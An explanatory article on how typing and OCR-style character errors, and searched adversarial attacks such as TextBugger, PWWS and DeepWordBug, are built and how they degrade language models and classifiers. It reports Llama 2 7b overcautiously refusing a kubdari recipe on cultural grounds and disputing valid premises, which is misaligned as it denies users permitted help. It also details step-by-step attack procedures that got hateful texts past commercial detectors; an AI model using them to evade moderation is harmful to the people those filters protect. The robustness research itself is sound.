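# Typing and OCR-style character errors in prompts to large language models: how attacks make them and what they do to the answers

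## Character errors, tokens and how damage is measured

A character error is a wrong, missing, extra or misplaced character in a word. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive many of them. People mistype, and optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns pictures of pages into text, confuses similarly shaped letters. Researchers also deliberately add character errors to prompts (the text that a user or program sends to a model) to measure how much worse the answers get and how badly a hostile user could disrupt them.

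A made-up prompt shows the two everyday sources side by side:

- Clean: How many returns did the store log in July 2010?
- With typing errors: How mnay returna did the stre log in July 2010?
- With OCR errors: How many retums did the store 1og in Ju1y 2O1O?

Typing errors, or typos, depend on the keyboard layout and how the hands move, while OCR errors depend on the shapes of the characters on the page. For example, OCR software may read "rn" as "m", the letter l as the digit 1, or a zero as a capital O.

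Typing errors mostly occur in users' own messages. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to screen 500 real inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. More than 40% contained typing errors, grammatical mistakes or content unrelated to the question. That figure combines all three, so it is only an upper limit on the share with typing errors.

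OCR errors enter prompts when someone scans a document, such as an invoice or an old newspaper, and passes the recovered text to a model. Which errors reach the model depends on the OCR software. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) printed pages containing scrambled words and had 15 systems transcribe them. The traditional OCR programs never restored a scrambled word to its proper spelling, but some vision-language models (language models that also accept images) did. Of olmOCR-2-7B's mistakes on scrambled words, 58.63% were restorations of the proper spelling, while Gemini-3-Flash made no mistakes of that kind. Transcription may therefore correct a misprint before the answering model receives the text.

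A deliberate attacker can use either route, typed message or document. The difference is that the attacker picks the errors.

### The basic edits

Most studies build their errors from a short list of edits.

| Edit | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key substitution | The finger lands beside the right key | returns → returna |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters change places | many → mnay |
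| Deletion | A keystroke goes missing | store → stre |
| Insertion | The finger catches a second key | log → logh |
| Doubled letter | One key registers twice | log → logg |
| Missed space | Two words run together | the store → thestore |
| Look-alike substitution | One shape passes for another | 2010 → 2O1O |

Studies use "typo" for different mixtures of these errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, use substitution, insertion, deletion and transposition. They swap two letters only if different hands type them, since such slips often happen when the hands are mistimed, and leave numbers unchanged. Wang and colleagues mix keyboard slips with arbitrary wrong letters and a list of more than 13,000 groups of common misspellings. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software library that gives fixed definitions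 to 68 such text changes, warns that two results for "typos" may not describe the same edit.

### Look-alikes and homoglyphs

Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters*, ran three OCR programs on random strings in ten fonts. Visually similar characters accounted for 41.2% of the failures, and confusion between numbers and letters for another 23.9%. The most common mistake was reading a capital I as 1, l or a vertical bar. The programs also often confused S with 5, Z with 2, and B with 8. Some errors change the length of the word because the software misplaces the boundary between letters, turning "rn" into "m" or "cl" into "d". The strings had clean backgrounds, so the percentages reflect confusable shapes and are of little use for predicting errors on smudged or crooked scans.

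A person can make the same swaps deliberately. Leetspeak, the habit of writing 3 for e and 0 for o, produces text that looks much like bad OCR output.

Homoglyphs are characters that look identical but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For example, the Latin letter e is U+0065 and the Cyrillic letter е is U+0435. A careful reader can spot the zero in "d0ctor" but not a Cyrillic е in "returns", although a computer that compares the altered word with its normal spelling finds no match. Homoglyphs in English text seldom come from scanning. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, attribute them to copying between systems, faulty encoding and malicious input.

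Pages that mix two alphabets are an exception. Uzbek official documents use both Latin and Cyrillic, sometimes within a sentence, and an OCR program can assign an "e" to the wrong alphabet. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) reports 359 homoglyph errors in 5,204 lines of scanned text, at a density almost five times higher on mixed pages than on single-alphabet ones. In 32 of these cases, the entire word had moved to the other alphabet.

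### What the model receives: tokens

Before a language model processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a learned list of values. Everything the model computes starts from those values, so it does not work on letters directly.

Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts with single symbols. It merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token, then repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones as several. The 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

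A misspelling is usually a rare string, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 both keep "doctor" whole, but GPT-4o's splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Swapping two letters thus replaces a familiar token with two or three different tokens. ByT5, which works on single bytes, instead receives the same six symbols with the last two swapped.

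Tokenizers split correctly spelled words too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows that the tokenizer of Phi-3.5-mini splits "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". Not every error causes a split, either. A tokenizer built on web text may well hold "teh" as a single token because many people type it. Some errors also produce another ordinary word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, both spellings were single tokens, but 6 of their 14 models still went wrong. Researchers nonetheless usually suspect fragmentation when they explain why character errors do harm.

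### Random noise and searched attacks

A perturbation is any change a researcher makes to an input to test a model. The original input is called the clean prompt, and the changed version is called the perturbed prompt. How the researcher chooses the perturbation matters as much as what it looks like.

Random noise is added at a set rate, in places chosen by chance and without using the model's response. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) randomly picks how many tokens of a question to damage, then gives each one a neighbouring-key typo or a doubled letter. It leaves program code and answer-format instructions unchanged, so that a lower score reflects the altered wording rather than a broken task.

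A searched attack consults a model while it chooses. The algorithm tries edits, checks the output of the victim model, and keeps the edits that lower its score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a test of models on altered instructions, write the aim as an optimisation:

maximise Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ) over all δ in C

P is the clean instruction, δ the perturbation, x a test question and y its correct answer. The function f is the model, and the loss L grows as the response departs from y. C is the set of perturbations the attack allows. Because the sum runs over the whole dataset, the attack searches for one misspelt instruction that worsens as many answers as possible.

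Finding one such instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, so Zhu and colleagues worked with samples of the data. They tested GPT-4 with the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT instead of running a new search. Researchers call this reuse of edits on a different model "transfer".

Random edits and a search for harmful edits can give very different results on the same question. Suppose a question allows 100 different single-character edits, and 3 of them turn a right answer wrong. A random edit does harm 3% of the time, while a search that can try all 100 always succeeds. Both results are correct, but the random test estimates typical damage, while the search approximates the worst case. Real attacks try only a fraction of the possible edits, so a failed attack does not prove that no harmful edit exists.

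Zhu and colleagues blur this distinction by presenting their attacks as a simulation of users' mistakes. The individual misspellings may well look ordinary, since at least 85% of the people in their human study found the altered prompts acceptable, but a typist does not try out several misspellings and send the most harmful one. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work for this reason and takes its own errors from slips on a QWERTY keyboard. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their simulated noise from attacks. Random noise, however, can be no more realistic than the program that generates it.

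### Measuring the change in the text

Some measures describe how much the prompt has changed and others how much the answers have changed. They are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages.

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The typed version of the store prompt is 4 changes from the clean one. "returna" and "stre" count as one change each, and "mnay" counts as two, unless the measure treats a swap as a single change. The OCR version is 6 changes away. Dividing by the 48 characters of the clean prompt, including spaces, gives a character error rate of about 8% for the typed version and 12.5% for the OCR version.

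Word error rate works on whole words:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the clean text. The typed prompt has 3 wrong words out of 10, a rate of 30%, and the OCR prompt has 4, a rate of 40%. A word with one wrong letter counts as much as a word of gibberish. A missed space counts for even more. Typing "thestore" for "the store" drops only one character, but it counts as one substituted word and one deleted word, which adds 20 percentage points to the rate in a ten-word prompt.

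Wang and colleagues use word error rate to grade how noisy their prompts are, and Lee and colleagues use the same formula to score how well a system transcribes a page. Neither use measures the quality of an answer.

### Measuring the change in the answers

For tasks with an answer key, the simplest measure is the performance drop: the clean score minus the perturbed score, in percentage points. The performance drop rate divides that by the clean score:

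performance drop rate = (clean − perturbed) / clean = 1 − perturbed / clean

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly on clean prompts and 72% on perturbed ones has a performance drop of 8 points and a drop rate of 1 − 72/80, or 10%. A weaker model that falls from 30% to 27% has the same drop rate but loses only 3 points.

Comparing a fall in percentage points with a drop rate, which is the fall as a share of the original score, can make the smaller loss look larger. Zhao and colleagues found that models of the Qwen family fell from about 40% to about 27% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, at a rate of 70 typos per 100 words. That is a fall of 13 points, or a drop rate of about 33%. Zhu and colleagues report an average drop rate of 18% on mathematics under TextBugger, an attack that misspells words. Even in the same unit, the comparison is poor, because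 the studies used different models and Zhao and colleagues put errors only in the problems, while Zhu and colleagues put them only in the instructions.

A drop rate is negative when a model does better on the perturbed prompts. On a test with four options, guessing alone scores about 25%, so a model that starts at 80% is unlikely to lose more than 69% of its score, however bad the text. The average drop rate across tasks can also differ from the drop in the average score. If the score on one task falls from 80 to 72 and on another from 20 to 10, the mean of the two drop rates is 30%, but the mean score falls from 50 to 41, a drop of 18%.

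Open-ended requests, such as for a letter or advice, have no answer key, so researchers often use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (a person or another language model) prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. No formula converts win rates into accuracy. A fall from 60% to 54% means that the judge preferred the reference more often, not that 6% of the answers became wrong, and the same answers could have produced a different fall against a stronger or weaker reference.

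These figures are all averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", in 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Mean accuracy fell by 0.85 points, but around fifty of each model's answers changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

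## How TextBugger and PWWS choose their edits

Studies of robustness often list TextBugger and PWWS together. The attacks date from 2018 and 2019, before today's chatbots, and were built to fool text classifiers, programs that sort a text into one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, takes a film review and returns probabilities for "positive" and "negative", and the higher one determines the label.

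Both attacks use those probabilities to choose their edits. Suppose a classifier gives a hostile review a 90% probability of being negative, and the attacker wants the label "positive". An edit that lowers the probability to 80% does not change the label but brings it closer to flipping, so the algorithm keeps the edit and moves on to another word. It stops when the label flips. The two attacks rank the words differently, but the more important difference is that TextBugger mostly misspells words, while PWWS replaces them with other correctly spelled words and so makes no typos.

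### How TextBugger ranks the words

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the attack. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can inspect its internal values. In the black-box version, the attacker can only submit texts and read the probabilities the classifier returns, like any customer of a commercial service.

The white-box version ranks words by gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Since a classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, the attacker can calculate how strongly a small change in those numbers would move the probability of the correct class:

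C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the review, xᵢ is its i-th word, y is the correct class, and F_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to y. The algorithm sorts the words by C and starts with the word with the highest C.

Without gradients, the black-box version has to find the important words by trial. It begins with whole sentences, because most sentences in a review describe the film and only a few carry the verdict. The algorithm sends each sentence to the classifier on its own, discards those whose label differs from that of the whole review, and sorts the rest by their probability for the review's class. Within each remaining sentence, it then deletes one word at a time and records the fall:

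C(wⱼ) = F_y(w₁, …, w_m) − F_y(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, w_m)

Suppose a classifier rates the invented review "The plot drags. The acting is awful. I liked the music." 90% negative as a whole, and its three sentences 75%, 97% and 8% negative on their own. The algorithm skips the sentence about the music because it counts as positive, and starts with the sentence about the acting. Deleting "awful" lowers that sentence from 97% to 52% negative, which gives the word a score of 0.45. Deleting "acting" lowers it only to 94%, for a score of 0.03. The algorithm therefore attacks "awful" first.

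### Five edits and a stopping rule

For each word on the list, TextBugger generates up to five replacements, which Li and colleagues call bugs. The examples are theirs.

| Edit | What it does | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | Drops a letter, but never the first or last | folish |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent letters, but never the first or last | fooilsh |
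| Sub-C | Replaces a character with a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Sub-W | Replaces the whole word with a near neighbour | silly |

Two of the edits have length limits. Insert applies only to words of fewer than six characters, since a space could split a longer word into two real ones, and Swap only to words of more than four. (By that rule "f oolish" should not occur, so the example shows the edit rather than the limit.)

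The first four edits change characters. Delete, Swap and the neighbouring-key substitutions in Sub-C imitate typing errors, while Sub-C's look-alike substitutions, such as 0 for o, resemble OCR errors and leetspeak. Sub-W replaces the whole word, taking its candidates from the word's five nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Words that are close together can still differ in meaning. In one common set of vectors, the team found "better" close to "worst", a swap that would reverse the verdict of a review, so they chose another set, called GloVe.

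The algorithm tries every candidate in the full review and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct class the most. In the invented review, the results for "awful" might look like this:

| Candidate | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| awful (unchanged) | 90% |
| aw ful | 70% |
| awfl | 66% |
| afwul | 68% |
| awfu1 | 61% |
| dreadful | 89% |

TextBugger would choose "awfu1". The review still counts as negative at 61%, so the algorithm moves to the next word in the sentence. If changing "acting" to "actng" lowers the figure to 47%, the label flips and the attack succeeds.

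After each replacement, TextBugger also compares the altered review with the original. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the cosine drops to 0.8 or below, TextBugger stops working on that review. It does not undo earlier edits, so it can fail on a review even when a different combination of edits would have changed the classifier's answer.

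### What TextBugger did to classifiers

Li and colleagues measured TextBugger's success rate, the share of attacked texts whose label flips, in white-box tests on three classifiers. On IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, the rate was 95.2% for logistic regression (a simple statistical model), 90.5% for a convolutional neural network (CNN) and 86.7% for an LSTM, another kind of neural network. The attack changed between 4.2% and 6.9% of the words.

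The team also modified a random 10% of the words in each review. This changed more words but flipped only 2.7%, 1.3% and 0.8% of the reviews, so most of the attack's effect comes from choosing which words to change.

The black-box version worked about as well. Its success rate on IMDB ranged from 65.7% to 100% across ten sentiment services and models. It succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, changing 1.2% of the words in the attack on Amazon's, and 70.1% of the time against Google's. TextBugger also changed the label on 60.1% of the texts sent to Google's Perspective, which detects abusive comments. These results are for the services as they were in 2018.

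The edits TextBugger selected were often not the ones typists make. Inserted spaces were the most common edit against Microsoft and Amazon, while character substitutions were the most common against IBM, fastText (a model from Facebook) and all the abusive-comment detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that common misspellings already appear in the text used to train word vectors, so a classifier may have learned something about them. A form like "fo0lish" is rare enough to count as an unknown word. If so, the search selects everyday typos less often because they are less likely to mislead the classifier.

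Edits that worked on one model often failed on another. The team edited film reviews to fool their own classifiers, then sent them to five outside services and models. Between 14.5% and 39.5% of the reviews also fooled the outside system, depending on which classifier and system were paired. This matters for chatbots because researchers often cannot search for effective edits on them directly.

### Could people still understand the reviews?

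Li and colleagues showed paid online workers 500 clean texts and 500 attacked texts that had all fooled a classifier, and asked them to judge the sentiment of the reviews and the toxicity of the comments. The workers gave 94.9% of the attacked texts their original label, the figure that later work most often repeats, compared with 95.5% of the clean texts.

The workers' 94.9% accuracy on the altered reviews is strong evidence that the overall verdict remained clear, though they could choose the right one of two labels without deciphering every word. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and found 30.1% of the added errors and 38.0% of the errors already there, so TextBugger's edits stood out no more than ordinary mistakes. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest.

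A spell checker did better than the workers. The team ran the attacked texts through Microsoft's context-aware checker and measured success again. On IMDB the results were:

| Target | Success without spell check | Success with spell check |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% |

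The checker removed between two thirds and four fifths of TextBugger's successes. Li and colleagues stress that the attack remained effective, and a success rate above 20% is a problem for a moderation system. The checker corrected less than 10% of the Sub-W replacements, because a word like "silly" is spelled correctly. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about the checker could use more of these replacements. A smaller share of the attack's edits would then be typos.

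### PWWS: ranking synonyms

PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) wanted altered texts to have correct spelling and grammar and keep the original meaning, so their attack takes replacement words from WordNet, a large database that groups English words with their synonyms.

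Names have no synonyms, so PWWS uses a separate rule for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. It picks the most frequent entity of the same type from those that never occur in training texts of the correct class. In a positive review, for instance, it could replace one city with another that appears only in negative reviews.

For each word, PWWS first chooses the best substitute. It tries all the candidates one at a time and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct class the most. The size of that fall is the gain:

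ΔP*ᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x*ᵢ)

P(y | x) is the probability of the correct class for the original text, and x*ᵢ is the text with the best substitute in place of word i.

PWWS then measures how much the classifier relies on the original word. It replaces the word with a marker for "unknown word" and again records the fall, which is the word's saliency:

S(x, wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂ᵢ)

PWWS's saliency test is close to TextBugger's deletion test, except that a placeholder stays where the word was. Saliency and gain can differ greatly. If a classifier depends heavily on "awful" but treats "dreadful" the same way, "awful" has high saliency, but replacing it with "dreadful" yields almost no gain.

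The final score combines the two:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔP*ᵢ

The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each saliency and divides each result by the total. Here is an invented text in which only three words have substitutes worth considering, with the softmax taken over those three for simplicity:

| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Gain | H |
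|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.388 | 0.25 | 0.097 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.294 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

PWWS replaces the second word before the first, although the classifier relies more on the first. This is partly because the softmax flattens differences in saliency. The first word has 15 times the saliency of the third but only 1.3 times the weight. Multiplying saliency by gain directly would have put the first word ahead of the second, with a score of 0.075 against 0.040. In practice, the order depends mostly on the gain, and saliency matters mainly when the gains are close.

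PWWS replaces words in descending order of H, checking the label after each replacement, and stops when the label changes or no words are left. It does not recalculate the scores after each replacement, even though one replacement can alter the effect of the next. Unlike TextBugger, it has no similarity limit and relies on the synonyms to preserve the meaning.

### What PWWS did to classifiers

In the best-known result, Ren and colleagues used PWWS to attack a word-level convolutional network on IMDB reviews. The network's accuracy fell from 86.55% to 5.50%, a performance drop of 81 points and a drop rate of 94%, as defined earlier. PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, or about 12 in a review of average length. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 84.86% to 2.00%.

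Those are also the attack's most favourable results. A film review has only two possible labels, so pushing the text away from one pushes it towards the other. On AG's News, which sorts news articles into four categories, a similar network's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 56.72%, and PWWS had to replace 16.76% of the words. On Yahoo! Answers questions, which span ten topics, accuracy fell from 96.01% to 57.71%, but PWWS replaced 25.43% of the words, which is harder to call a small change.

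Compared with ordering words by saliency alone, ordering them by the score H mostly saves edits. With the same choice of substitutes, saliency alone cut the IMDB network's accuracy to 9.64%, not far from the 5.50% of PWWS, but it replaced more of the words (14.38%). Random synonyms cut accuracy to 45.36% while replacing 22.01% of the words. That method kept swapping until the label changed, so it was not strictly random noise.

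Many of the published examples keep their meaning after the edit. One changes "funny" to "laughable" in a fond review of a bad film, and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. Others are less convincing. In one negative review, the only edit turns a rating of "1/10" into "7", apparently under the named-entity rule, since rival methods in the same comparison also turn other numbers into 7. A person who read "I gave this movie 7!" might well be unsure whether the review was negative.

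In the PWWS human test, six paid workers labelled reviews from the attack on the convolutional network with 98% accuracy on the clean texts and 93% on the altered ones. For the LSTM, accuracy fell from 93% to 88%. These five-point drops are small compared with the classifiers' losses, but larger than the 0.6-point drop in the TextBugger study. The two studies used different texts and workers, so the results don't prove that synonyms confuse people more than misspellings do, but they do suggest that correctly spelled substitutions can change a text's meaning.

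Both attacks still succeed against classifiers. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used them to disguise 120 hateful texts from three detectors, including OpenAI's and Google's. TextBugger got 77% to 87% of the texts through, depending on the detector, and PWWS got 86% to 93% through while changing a smaller share of the words. PWWS needed more queries, roughly 460 to 510 per text against 130 to 185 for TextBugger, because it tests the substitutes for every word before it replaces any.

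### Why PWWS makes no typos

Ren and colleagues deliberately keep typos out of PWWS because a spell checker in front of the classifier can easily remove them. A drop in accuracy under PWWS is therefore evidence about synonyms and names, and averaging it with TextBugger's results does not measure robustness to typos.

For the same reason, the team left DeepWordBug out of their comparison. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced this related attack, which edits only characters, shortly before TextBugger. DeepWordBug scores words by their effect on the classifier's output, then applies a random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion to the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed edit distance. Unlike TextBugger, it does not test several misspellings of a word and keep the most damaging one.

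With up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug lowered the accuracy of a word-based LSTM by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets. Editing randomly chosen words lowered it by 7%. The type of misspelling made little difference because the LSTM had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Language models' tokenizers split different misspellings into different pieces, so the accuracy lost by these older classifiers is a poor guide to how much the same edits would affect a chatbot.

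Gao and colleagues also put the spell-checker argument to the test, with an ordinary autocorrect program. Their LSTM for news articles had an accuracy of 88.45% on clean text:

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after autocorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% |

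Ren and colleagues are therefore right about light misspellings but too confident about heavy ones, because the program often cannot recover the intended word once two letters are missing. People can also find such edits when they look for them. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, readers comparing long articles often missed DeepWordBug's changes, but those who knew of the attack and read carefully located 96% of them.

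### No class probability in an open-ended answer

Researchers have since applied TextBugger and PWWS to chatbot prompts. The first obstacle is that every step of both attacks uses the probability of the correct class, F_y(x) or P(y | x). A request for a letter of complaint has no list of classes and no single correct answer, so this probability is undefined.

The problem remains when the task has fixed answers but the service returns only text. Suppose a chatbot replies "negative" to the invented review. Deleting "acting" still gives "negative", and deleting "awful" probably does too. If so, both words score zero, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing which one to attack. In *OpenAttack*, a software toolkit for attacks on text models, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) distinguish score-based attacks, which need the model's probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which need only the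 final label. They list PWWS and DeepWordBug as score-based, and TextBugger as using either gradients or scores.

There are ways around this, each with a drawback. If the chatbot's provider reveals the probabilities of individual tokens, a researcher can compare those of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, but this works only for questions with a short list of answers. A researcher can also replace the class probability with a measure of how wrong the answers are over a whole dataset, as Zhu and colleagues do in the formula given earlier, but this requires known correct answers and many more queries. A third option is to find the edits on an ordinary classifier and paste them into the prompt. These edits are not chosen to exploit the chatbot's own weak points, and the low transfer rates between classifiers suggest that they would do less damage. For open-ended answers, a judge's rating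 could serve as the score, but each trial edit would then require a complete new answer and a new rating.

### The toolkit version may be a different attack

The second obstacle is that few researchers write these attacks from scratch. Most use a toolkit, whose version of an attack can differ from the paper's. The most prominent toolkit, *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), builds every attack from four parts: a goal (such as a changed label), a set of constraints, a way of altering words and a search method. A ready-made combination is called a recipe and can be run with a single command. The difficulty just described also applies to the recipes, because the toolkit requires a classification model to return an array of scores.

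The code for TextBugger in TextAttack quotes the five edits from the original paper in its comments. What it then runs is somewhat different:

| Part of the attack | Original paper | TextAttack recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Space inside words of fewer than six characters | Space inside a word, with no such limit in the recipe |
| Delete | An inner letter | The same |
| Swap | Inner letters of words longer than four | Inner letters, with no such limit in the recipe |
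| Sub-C | Look-alikes or neighbouring keys | Homoglyphs only |
| Sub-W | Five nearest neighbours in GloVe | Five nearest neighbours in a different set of vectors |
| Ranking | Sentences first, then words | Words only, by deletion |
| Very common words ("stop words") | Open to edits | Exempt |

The change to Sub-C matters most for the study of typing errors. The original edit could replace m with n, a plausible typing slip. The recipe instead substitutes homoglyphs, which ordinary typing does not produce, although it could have used TextAttack's separate function for neighbouring keys. An attack that skips stop words also cannot find one of the original paper's example edits, in which TextBugger only capitalised the word "no". Li and colleagues report that this edit affected the prediction.

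The overview of TextAttack by Morris and colleagues lists only character edits for TextBugger, but the toolkit's code also replaces whole words. A study that reports only "TextBugger, from TextAttack", without the version or printed examples, therefore doesn't fully specify its perturbations.

Zeng and colleagues ran the attacks in their toolkit, OpenAttack, against BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained to classify short film-review sentences. PWWS succeeded on 78% of the sentences, DeepWordBug on 46%, and a gradient-based TextBugger on only 25%. In the original TextBugger paper, TextBugger had beaten DeepWordBug on every service tested. The software may not fully explain the reversal, since the classifier and the texts also differed, but the ranking of the two attacks clearly depends on the set-up.

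TextAttack's version of PWWS also omits part of the original attack, the named-entity swap, because that step requires the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. It searches only over WordNet synonyms. Many later results probably rely on this version, since researchers still use the toolkit. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, used TextAttack to test a defence against both PWWS and TextBugger, and noted that the toolkit offered little support for newer attacks.

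## Judged quality of answers to mistyped instructions

Researchers usually test whether typing errors worsen open-ended answers by having another language model judge the answers. *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test how easy chatbots are to use for people who mistype their requests or word them unusually. It simulated the mistyping with TextBugger, PWWS and a third attack. The models it tested are now old, but it is still one of the few studies of how such edits affect open-ended answers.

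### How E-Bench works

The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for comparing chatbots. Zhang and colleagues picked 205 at random for what they call the typing attack. They sorted the other 600 by length and used GPT-4 to make the 200 shortest more colloquial, simplify the 200 longest, and paraphrase the 200 in between at about the same length.

For the typing attack, the team ran three programs from the OpenAttack toolkit at a rate of one edit per ten words. TextBugger misspells or replaces words, and PWWS swaps in synonyms. The third program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns to produce realistic samples, to rewrite a whole sentence as a similar, grammatical one. The attack changed only the instruction and not any attached material, such as the line of Python in a request to convert code into Ruby. The team then read all the altered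 prompts to make sure people could still understand them.

Six models answered both versions of each prompt. GPT-4 compared every answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the team calculated the drop in the win rate:

Δ = wr(r′, r̂) − wr(r, r̂)

Here r′ is the answer to the clean prompt, r the answer to the perturbed prompt, r̂ the reference answer, and wr the win rate against that reference.

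In the table, "7b" and "13b" give a model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable numbers. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 trained further on conversations from ShareGPT. The last column is an average over the three kinds of rewording and comes from the other 600 prompts.

| Model | Win rate, clean | Win rate, typing attack | Drop | Drop from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7b | 73.28% | 59.50% | 13.78 | 10.56 |
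| Llama 2-chat 13b | 75.85% | 60.98% | 14.87 | 5.00 |
| Vicuna 7b | 75.36% | 61.71% | 13.65 | 4.92 |
| Vicuna 13b | 84.30% | 71.50% | 12.80 | 2.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.41% | 82.61% | 10.80 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4 | 93.96% | 88.65% | 5.31 | 2.41 |
| Mean | 82.69% | 70.83% | 11.87 | 5.11 |

The typing attack lowered every model's win rate more than rewording did, and the average drop was more than twice as large. All six models still beat the reference on most prompts, partly because the reference was weak. GPT-4 beats it 94% of the time, so an answer can get noticeably worse and still win.

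Zhang and colleagues also say that Vicuna 13b was about as stable as GPT-4, and suggest that a model may not need reinforcement learning from human preferences to be easy to use. The two models did lose similar amounts under rewording (2.37 and 2.41 points), but under the typing attack Vicuna 13b lost more than twice as much as GPT-4.

### What the failures look like

One published failure began with a request to Llama 2 7b for Google searches about coding. The attack changed the request to "Come up with some search queeirs on 600gle about coidng stuff." The model's answer to the clean prompt included "How to learn coding for beginners". Its answer to the altered prompt warned the user against offensive language and suggested "How to improve mental health and well-being".

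The model's answer mentions Google, so it recovered the most heavily damaged word, but it missed the topic, "coidng", in which only two letters were swapped. Three of the example's eleven words are damaged, well above the stated rate of one edit per ten words. The short prompt that illustrates the typing attack at the start of the paper has a similar share of errors, with "commad", "Ruuby" and a lower-case "python" among its fourteen words.

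When Zhang and colleagues reviewed answers from Llama 2 7b that had fallen behind the reference after rewording, they sorted the failures into four types:

- "Challenge": the model disputes the facts in the prompt. Asked why the Anki browser (part of a flashcard program) closes at every launch, it replied that Anki has no browser.
- "Safety": the model declines on ethical grounds. It refused to give a recipe for kubdari, a Georgian dish, because the dish belongs to a specific culture.
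- "Refusal": the model treats the request as incomplete. Asked for popular crime shows, it wanted to know the sub-genre.
- "Other": everything else, including inaccurate answers and inconsistent judging.

The most common failures were challenges, followed by safety refusals. Neither has much to do with how well the prompt is written. The Anki question that worked had a stray capital and a lower-case "i", while the paraphrase that failed was tidy. GPT-4 didn't fail in these ways, so over-cautious training probably explains much of Llama 2 7b's 10.56-point drop under rewording.

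The team classified the "600gle" answer as "other" and attributed most of the damage from the typing attack to models misunderstanding the request. Its annotators noticed that if the model understood the prompt and started answering early on, the answer was usually as good as before. This suggests that the 11.87 points come from a minority of answers that went badly wrong rather than a slight decline in all of them.

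Zhang and colleagues drew attention maps of Llama 2 7b to look for a cause inside the model. These maps show how heavily the model weights each token when processing others. When the attack changed "moon" to "mon", the word received less attention. Rewording had similar effects. After a paraphrase replaced "regular expression" with "regex", the attention between that term and the keyword "address" almost disappeared. In a colloquial prompt about cookies, the tokenizer split "whipping" in two, and "cookies" attended to the meaningless piece "ipping".

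These maps fit the fragmentation explanation from the first section, but they are weak evidence for it. The team chose cases where the answer had become much worse, so it is unclear whether attention shifts just as much when the answer stays good. The maps also don't show whether restoring the attention would restore the answer.

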